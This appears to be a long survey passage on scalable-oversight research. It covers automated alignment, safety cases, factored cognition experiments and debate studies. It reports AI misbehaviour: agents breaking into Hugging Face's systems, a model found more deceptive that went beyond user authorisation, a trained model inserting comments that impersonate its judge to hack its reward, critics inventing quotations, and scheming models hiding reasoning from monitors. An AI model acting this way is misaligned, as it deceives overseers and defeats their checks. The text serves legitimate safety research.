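Chen and colleagues chose failures for which a test, rather than a fallible person, shows whether a repair worked. People still had to choose the failures and decide whether the tests captured them. Agents have nothing to optimise against if a failure is too rare or too new to have a test. The study also did not examine whether the repairs survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

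### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns work that has no such test. It considers a plan in which people and today's AI agents study the next generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents join the team assessing the following generation. As in the induction behind amplification, one bad step can undermine everything that follows.

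Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, and focus on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success, especially those that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding whether an honesty test on a weak model is good evidence about a stronger one. As in RLHF, training on approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

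Even sound studies can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose that each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss the model, the overall chance is at least 5%. AI researchers that share training data and weights (the numbers a network learns) are especially likely to make the same mistakes, so voting among copies can also fail. They can also produce more studies than people can check for shared assumptions.

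Science usually corrects such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such correction, because a misaligned system might be deployed and do irreparable harm before anyone finds the error.

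Anthropic's results don't answer this objection. Its researchers had correct answers to compare with, so they could expose the agents' tricks and see that a method gained almost nothing in production. On a fuzzy task, the same failures might look like progress. Still, the objection explains how errors could escape notice but not how often they would, so it doesn't show that automation must fail.

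Breaking fuzzy tasks into easier ones might help, but Bowkis and colleagues think existing schemes such as debate are not enough. Some of the smaller tasks would still need difficult judgements, and the schemes have no good way to combine many uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new schemes on questions that only experts can judge, so that there is an answer to check against.

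### Reasons for confidence in advance

Irving and others founded the nonprofit Resolution in June 2026, originally as Sequent. In its launch announcement, Resolution argues that the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give "a priori confidence", meaning confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that things will go well. It describes most of their methods as reactive and says they may work but give little insight into when they will stop working.

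The other founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics, and colleagues from AISI and Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

They want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to long tasks in the outside world, but they don't promise a proof that a neural network is safe. Some reasons might come from a better scientific understanding of how networks learn, and others from asymptotic guarantees, which show that under certain assumptions the risk becomes tolerably low with enough training. Resolution plans to pursue many lines of research at once and says that all of them could fail.

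Resolution's founders think theory makes their planned automation safer, because they can check an apparent advance against both mathematics and experiments. But they are "not confident that automation will work in time", and they cite the concerns of Bowkis and colleagues. Like the companies, Resolution depends on AI to do research, but it requires a reason to trust the result before the dangerous system exists.

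Resolution's $160 million comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Resolution says $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It chose to stay outside the companies partly so that it can speak out if it finds only obstacles.

### Safety cases for training

Companies that rely on testing still need to decide how much evidence is enough to continue. One approach is to require a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

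OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that it also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On 29 September it called for safety cases for frontier training and published guidelines for the reinforcement-learning stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures, including penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, keeping tamper-proof records and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects danger. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as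 those for aviation or nuclear power.

At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests exposed a problem before release and the company acted on it, which is what supporters of testing hope for.

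By November, OpenAI's process included safety cases, and a model needed a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that during training it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on isolating models and restricting what they can do.

OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind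 it. If a model could hide its reasoning, investigators might also miss attempts at subversion during tests and internal use, so several parts of the safety case could fail together.

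## Can complex reasoning be split into small steps?

Amplification works only if people can do hard thinking in short, separate pieces. Debate needs something similar, because the judge has to settle a large question by examining one small claim. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that most hard thinking can be divided this way.

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research lab that ran most of the early experiments, starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. The person has enough time to look up facts and do calculations, but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. However, the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and can delegate in turn. With two levels of copies, the group has 10,101 members and about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. With three levels, it has more than 100 working years.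 The question is how much of a century's work the group can do in 15-minute pieces when most members don't know the whole task.

The pieces are short because a model needs examples to learn from, and developers can record thousands of people working for ten minutes but hardly any working for ten years.

### What an unlimited tree could do

In theory, complex reasoning can be split into very simple steps. A tree of people who know only the rules could play perfect chess by searching every continuation. But with 30 legal moves at each turn and a game of 80 turns, the tree would end in about 10¹¹⁸ final positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

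Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) ranks the schemes by the classes of questions they could answer through such reasoning. As in the theory of debate, it models the person as a polynomial-time procedure. A scheme reaches a class if the person has some strategy that would make a perfectly trained model answer every question in the class correctly. Each class listed below contains the ones before it.

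| Class | Questions a computer can answer | Schemes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | In polynomial time | Imitating a person's answers |
| PSPACE | With a polynomial amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | In exponential time | HCH with plain messages, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | In exponential time, given the right certificate | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | In any finite time | HCH with pointers, market making with pointers |

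These are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to solve harder problems than its row indicates. Irving and colleagues rank amplification equal to debate because they limit the depth of amplification's tree, and Hubinger drops that limit. HCH can solve the hardest problems when its members can send pointers, as in meta-execution, because a short message can then refer to something of any size.

For plain messages, the proof has the members simulate, one step at a time, a Turing machine, which is a theoretical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. To work out the machine's state after step 1,000 and the symbol under the head, a member asks copies for the state and symbol after step 999 and for the symbols on either side, then looks up the machine's rule for what happens next. Those copies ask about step 998, and so on back to the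 start. The questions stay short even if the computation has 10³⁰ steps, because a step's number has only about 30 digits.

But the tree would be 10³⁰ levels deep. Iterated amplification adds one level per round, so 99 rounds would be enough for a binary tree with 10³⁰ members but would cover only 99 steps of this computation.

A reader of Hubinger's first version of the list raised another difficulty: if a perfectly trained model could answer questions that no physical machine can answer in practice, no real model will ever be perfectly trained. Safety arguments that assume perfect training then don't directly apply to real models. Hubinger broadly agreed, and replied that developers would need guarantees that hold even when training is imperfect. Rohin Shah found the proofs less informative than the original one for debate, because people expect a real debate to work roughly by narrowing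 a disagreement to a single point, but nobody expects an amplified system to simulate a Turing machine. He still thought the exercise was a worthwhile check.

### Finding the steps

In the proof, the members already have a program to follow, but nobody has one for most hard problems, so the group has to find the steps as well as carry them out.

A well-known puzzle shows the difference. Remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and ask whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. They can't, because opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other are left, while every domino covers one of each. Each step of that argument is easy to check. But an obvious way to divide the question is by where the first domino goes, then the second, and so on. A group that does this faces an enormous search and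 may never think of counting colours, because no single placement suggests it. Someone has to ask a different kind of question, such as what all the placements have in common.

Splitting reasoning into small steps is a bigger problem for amplification than for debate. In debate, a strong system finds the argument and the person checks a piece of it, so a good breakdown only needs to exist for each correct answer. In amplification, people or models of people also have to come up with the breakdown.

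People usually get better at splitting up problems as they learn. Someone who thinks about one problem for a hundred years also divides the work, taking one part at a time. But that person builds up skills and half-formed impressions, while the tree keeps only what its members write down. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proofs, is a common example of what might be lost. Shah replies that a group of a billion, or of 10³⁰, need not think as a person does and could find good questions by something closer to brute force. That would work only if members could recognise a promising question quickly, without following it to the end.

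### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, volunteers tried to solve programming puzzles in relay, an idea from Buck Shlegeris. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) that each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a shared code editor. The next player, who had not seen any of the earlier work, then took over.

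The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. The programmers, working in relay, spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Many of the unsolved problems may therefore have received too little time.

The failures are more informative than the score. The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One player described opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read and gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Unlike that job, finding a bug often required understanding the whole problem.

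Players also developed useful habits. They labelled notes so that others could skip them, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing what to do next. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone. They conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these problems, and they think players might improve with practice.

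The experiment also tested factored cognition only loosely. Ought (2018) explained that the software imposed a strict time limit but did not otherwise make anyone divide the problem. A player who happened to see the answer could ignore the notes and write the whole program. Shah predicted before any games took place that this might happen on a 45-minute problem. He expected a harder problem to take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone.

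### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

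The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step. For the top step, they had to assume the smaller claims were true and say how likely the main claim was. For a lower step, they said how likely a smaller claim was, given the quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. Evans announced the results on LessWrong and described the aim as learning whether both amplification and debate were viable.

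The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. Ought then looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims, provided that at least 80% of the claims it accepted were true. Under the best rule for arguments with smaller claims, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

This result is promising, but it depended heavily on the rule, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. A rule that required the 25th percentile of the judgements on each step to exceed 50% let nine false claims through and rejected twelve true ones.

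In eight of those nine false claims, judges failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could not expose the gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation could show what was missing from the argument.

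Sometimes the evidence was too spread out to fit in a short rebuttal. Another claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but a rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. True claims could fail for the same reason. A paragraph may praise a film overall though no single sentence does, so an expert cannot easily prove the point with a few short quotations.

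Ought concluded that judging arguments in pieces can expose some bad ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Its staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited the method, so the results may not apply to other material. The larger schemes rely on multiple layers of smaller claims, but the experiment did not show that adding one layer worked better than giving judges quotations for the main claim directly.

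When every step must pass, judging errors do more damage as trees get deeper. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time and one with 20 steps only 12%. Larger trees therefore need either better judgement at each step or arguments that can survive a few errors, as in Li and colleagues' version of debate.

### Wentworth's objection from organisations

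John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people should have expected such results. In 2022 he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and cited companies as evidence that people divide intellectual work badly. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, but the argument is substantial.

Wentworth grants that some problems divide well, as production lines show. But a safety scheme has to divide every problem and subproblem that comes up, and one that nobody can split without losing something crucial may spoil the result. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and the owner doesn't know which legal details matter. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He argues that people have had centuries and plenty of money to solve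 this problem and still have no general solution.

Another researcher made a similar point about engineering, where ten people can design a better device than one but, in his experience, have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to discover that the customer needs something different. Someone who sees only the question about the laser won't find either fix. He expected such a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

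Wei Dai replied that economists attribute much of the inefficiency of real organisations to people's conflicting interests, such as when employees exaggerate their own contribution. HCH would not have this problem, he argued, because copies of one person would have little reason to do this. Wentworth answered that well-meaning people also struggle to coordinate. He had seen this in start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly not trying to claim undue credit.

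An example from the discussion supports him on this point. During the pandemic, the members of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Later they let everyone do as they liked, but charged $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. They already trusted each other to be honest. The price helped because each person could see from it how much a risk mattered to the rest of the house, and people need this information even when they all want the same thing.

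Shah also argued that developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each new employee. He added that a tree could be far larger than any organisation and use methods that no organisation can. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but thought anyone relying on it should test it with people first. He rejected the argument from size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason for that trend to reverse.

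Wentworth also worried about which ideas would spread through such a tree. Suppose a member ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next member may pass it up. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and members would pass the most persuasive ones furthest, whether or not they were true, even if no member intended harm. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if members could run experiments, since a failed experiment can stop a persuasive but mistaken idea from spreading.

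Wentworth's analogy to companies is weak evidence about how copies of one mind would behave. The contract example is the strongest part of his case because it depends on what each person knows, and would apply even if everyone wanted the same thing.

### From toy problems to a million moves

Experiments with models have succeeded more clearly, mostly because researchers chose tasks that divide neatly. In the 2018 work on iterated amplification, a hand-written program split the questions. One of the five tasks was to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 64 shuffles, the system can find its position after 32 and then work out where 32 more would take it. Another task was to find the shortest path between two points on a network by joining short paths into longer ones.

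OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) reports that on all five tasks the system did about as well as one trained directly on correct answers, although it never saw those answers and learned only from how the program combined smaller results. Building each answer up from all its smaller parts would have taken exponentially more work, so distillation provided the kind of shortcut the method needs. But the researchers already knew a good way to divide each task, and every step followed an exact rule that a computer could check.

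*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, tackled a less tidy task, summarising whole books. The system cut a book into passages, summarised each one, then summarised groups of summaries until one remained. The researchers fixed this procedure in advance. People could give feedback without reading the whole book, because they could judge a step by comparing a summary with the passage or earlier summaries it came from.

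The model's summaries were as good as human-written ones for only about 5% of books. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. An early detail may matter only because of something that happens 300 pages later, but the model summarises the early passage without access to the later text. The final summary can therefore miss what the book is about even when the summary of each passage is accurate.

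*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) returned to a task with exact rules. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded replies that were badly formatted or suspiciously long, and repeated each step until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

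Without voting, an error rate of 0.2% per move would produce about 2,100 errors over the puzzle. If an answer needs a lead of three votes and errors are independent, the chance of any wrong move in the run falls below 1%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. So a small, fairly cheap model can reliably carry out a very long procedure if the procedure can be divided into tiny steps.

But the researchers had told the model how to choose each move, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a known plan. A computer could also have checked every move. Few questions that need human oversight are like this. Voting also gives no protection when the same input misleads every copy of the model.

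Recursive language models have the model itself split up the task. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, who described the method in 2025, store a long document outside the model. The model then writes code to search the document, cut out passages and call a model on each one. On a test that required comparing pairs of entries across a long list, GPT-5 scored close to zero when it read the list directly and 58 out of 100 when it worked recursively. The method also handled inputs many times longer than the model could read at once.

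The advantage came partly from the code, not only from splitting the question into smaller ones. On some tests, a model that could search the document but not call another model did as well or better. On short inputs, reading everything directly could also work better. The researchers could check the final answers against benchmarks, but nobody had to check the steps. A model that chooses its own subquestions will probably choose ones that help it answer, which may not be ones a person can judge.

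The study by Shi and colleagues comes closest to using such divisions for oversight. When a model split up the task and filled in the parts it was confident about, people's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions where the model was right, but they became worse at catching its mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

Splitting the task may not have caused the loss. Shi and colleagues also showed people up to three complete answers with reasons, without dividing the task, and accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by about as much, from 36.7% to 20.6%. The two methods used different models and the comparisons were observational, so the evidence is limited. In both methods, people saw the model's answers before giving their own, so it would be worth repeating the test with those answers hidden.

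### One long context

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, while keeping the whole problem in view. This avoids much of what went wrong in the relay. A model doesn't have to spend each turn reading somebody else's notes, and it can go back to an early assumption when a later step fails. It can also address a laser problem by changing the software.

Anthropic's automated researchers worked in roughly this way in 2026, since each copy devised and tested whole methods. Dividing a task still helps capability when a document is too long to read at once, when many searches can run in parallel, or when a mechanical task has so many steps that small errors add up. But developers have built capable systems without first showing that all hard thinking can be split into small steps.

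This weakens the case for using factored cognition to make systems capable, but not necessarily the case for using it in oversight. In a strictly divided system, the parts can influence one another only through short, plain-language messages that an overseer can read. A model working in one context may produce hundreds of pages, with the decisive mistake anywhere in them, and those pages may leave out what determined the answer. Readable messages don't remove Yudkowsky's worry that a harmful process could be spread over a million messages that each look harmless, but they give investigators a record of what each part was asked and what it replied.

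Requiring a model to work only in small pieces would probably make it weaker, perhaps so much weaker that developers would refuse to do it. A less restrictive option is to let the model find a solution however it likes, then have it justify that solution in small pieces. Debate already works like this, since it doesn't limit how the debaters prepare. Some pieces would still need contested judgements, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, and a shorter question isn't always easier to answer.

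Some conclusions are much easier to justify in pieces than others. If a model reports that two clauses in a long contract contradict each other, a lawyer can quickly check those clauses. If it reports that the contract contains no contradictions, the lawyer has no particular clauses to check and must read everything, trust the model's search, or rely on a rival system rewarded for finding a contradiction.

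## Do weaker judges reach the truth with rival systems' help?

A rival system that finds a contradiction in a contract is useful only if the lawyer then settles the dispute correctly. Researchers have tested how well people and language models judge disputes between rival systems.

### How the experiments work

The judge in such an experiment must not know the right answer, but the experimenters must know it to score the verdicts. They can put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding information, such as a story that only the debaters have read, or by showing everyone the same task and choosing debaters who are better at it than the judge. Usually one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

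The judge's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is the same judge answering alone. Another is consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where a person hears only from the system under review.

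Assigning the answer makes consultancy easy to beat. If an adviser who could choose freely would be right on 80% of questions, a judge who always believed the adviser would be too. If a coin toss decides which answer the adviser defends, the same judge is right only 50% of the time. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposed open consultancy in 2024, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses. The assigned version is still useful for studying advisers that set out to mislead.

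### From pixels to hidden stories

In the 2018 experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither debater could invent a pixel, so even the one arguing for the wrong digit had to use true evidence.

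Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested the idea with people in 2022. They collected written arguments for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long passages, and showed them to judges who could not read the full passages. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A second study added a round of rebuttals and also found no significant benefit.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges who could not see the story were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on human–AI deliberation. But debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same advantage.

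In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues optimised AI debaters to be persuasive, which helped judges answer questions about stories they had not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without the debaters' help.

Later that year, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. But it consistently improved on a judge answering alone only when the judge could not see the source text, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

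### Why a hidden text favours debate

Suppose the question is whether a character knew about a theft, and one sentence on page 12 settles it. A judge working alone had no access to that sentence, but the honest debater can quote it. In the later reading experiments, software confirmed that quotations were genuine, so the judge only had to understand what the sentence meant.

Much of the gain may therefore come from giving judges evidence they lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better.

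A judge can also be out of their depth. They may see every line of a difficult proof, including the wrong one, but quoting that line to them doesn't explain what is wrong with it. A person supervising a much more capable system is closer to this position, so experiments in which the judge can see the whole task are more informative about oversight. Most of the work from 2026 is of this kind.

### People who start with a false belief

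Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In each experiment, about half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who wrongly believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

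Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and up to 100 words a turn. Judges answered before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A change this large would be unusual if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, so their final accuracy may be no better than chance. They also had more room to improve than the consultancy group because they started below 50%.

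The judges' answers were more accurate when combined into group votes that gave confident judges more weight. The accuracy of these votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the answers. Letting people discuss the debate with one another had no measurable benefit.

The effect of debate varied between AI judges. Working alone and with no planted belief, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time, and debate raised this to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain (p = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The strongest of these judges were already right most of the time, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

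Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges deliberate after the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Adding copies of one judge is therefore a poor substitute for adding judges that make different mistakes.

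### The critic has to know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such uneven results. In its debates, a proposer answers a question and defends the answer, a critic decides whether to agree, and the judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so no one is assigned a false answer to defend. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

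The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers and so penalises a judge who simply trusts the proposer. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, the judge's accuracy is 80%, but the macro-F1 is only 0.44, the average of an F1 score of 0.89 for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones.

The table shows how macro-F1 changes when a critic joins. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

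| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points (p < 0.01) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points (p < 0.01) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82% | 31% |
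| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the disagreement without resolving it. Since both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairs are too few for a general rule. The first result also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded, since a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

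Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to produce more like it. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not produce the full benefit, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

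Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The whole gain came from the critic's first message, and removing the later exchanges changed few verdicts. These experiments therefore support using a critic more than they support the recursive part of the scheme.

### Debate as a training signal

Better labels do not guarantee a better model, because the model can still learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given.

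The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, Bob wrote a criticism before the judge decided. One model played both Alice and Bob. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each player's score was their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

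In the baseline, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, she did not learn these tactics, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

At its best, the model reached 74.7% accuracy with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that peak accuracy was higher with debate. The gain of two points is small, and they consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse after the peak. Without correct answers to measure against, developers wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid a collapse.

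The result depended on restricting Bob. In early trials without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think training debaters without a restriction like this would probably lead to hacking by default. They mention a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the trained model became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

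The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Allowing Alice a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, although she used it to accuse Bob in capital letters. Rebuttals can therefore help during training, even though they added nothing when judges only labelled fixed answers.

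These results are the best evidence so far that debate can improve a model and not just a judge's verdict. But the gap in ability between the judge and the trained model was modest. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, eight points below the trained model's best result. The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. He learned this only slowly, although he could classify solutions accurately when trained to do so directly. Debate may therefore be limited by how well a model can convince a weaker judge of the truth, even when the model can identify the truth itself.

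### Letting the advisers change their minds

Debaters who must keep defending an answer may hold on to it even after seeing a better argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them change sides. Two advisers who disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, each adviser either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge then gives a final answer.

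On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The largest gain in a single condition was 27.5 points. The comparison covers only questions where the advisers initially disagreed and one was right.

The method helps a weak judge by leaving fewer disputes to settle. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 disagreements, the advisers converge on the right answer in 50 and the wrong one in 15, and remain divided in 35. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses on the rest is right about 67 or 68 times. In a standard debate, the same judge would have to guess every time and would be right about 50 times. A judge who can pick the better side 80% of the time gets 80 right with debate and 78 with the collaborative method. Jiang and colleagues prove an advantage only for judges below some level of ability,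 and only if the advisers' confidence is reasonably well calibrated.

They also assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. This is a large assumption for a safety method, and debate was meant to avoid it. Two advisers who share a harmful goal could agree on a false answer, leaving the judge no dispute to examine. Jiang and colleagues reply that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. Given their assumption, the result is better evidence about getting information from cooperative experts than about supervising systems that might be trying to deceive.

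### Sabotaged research

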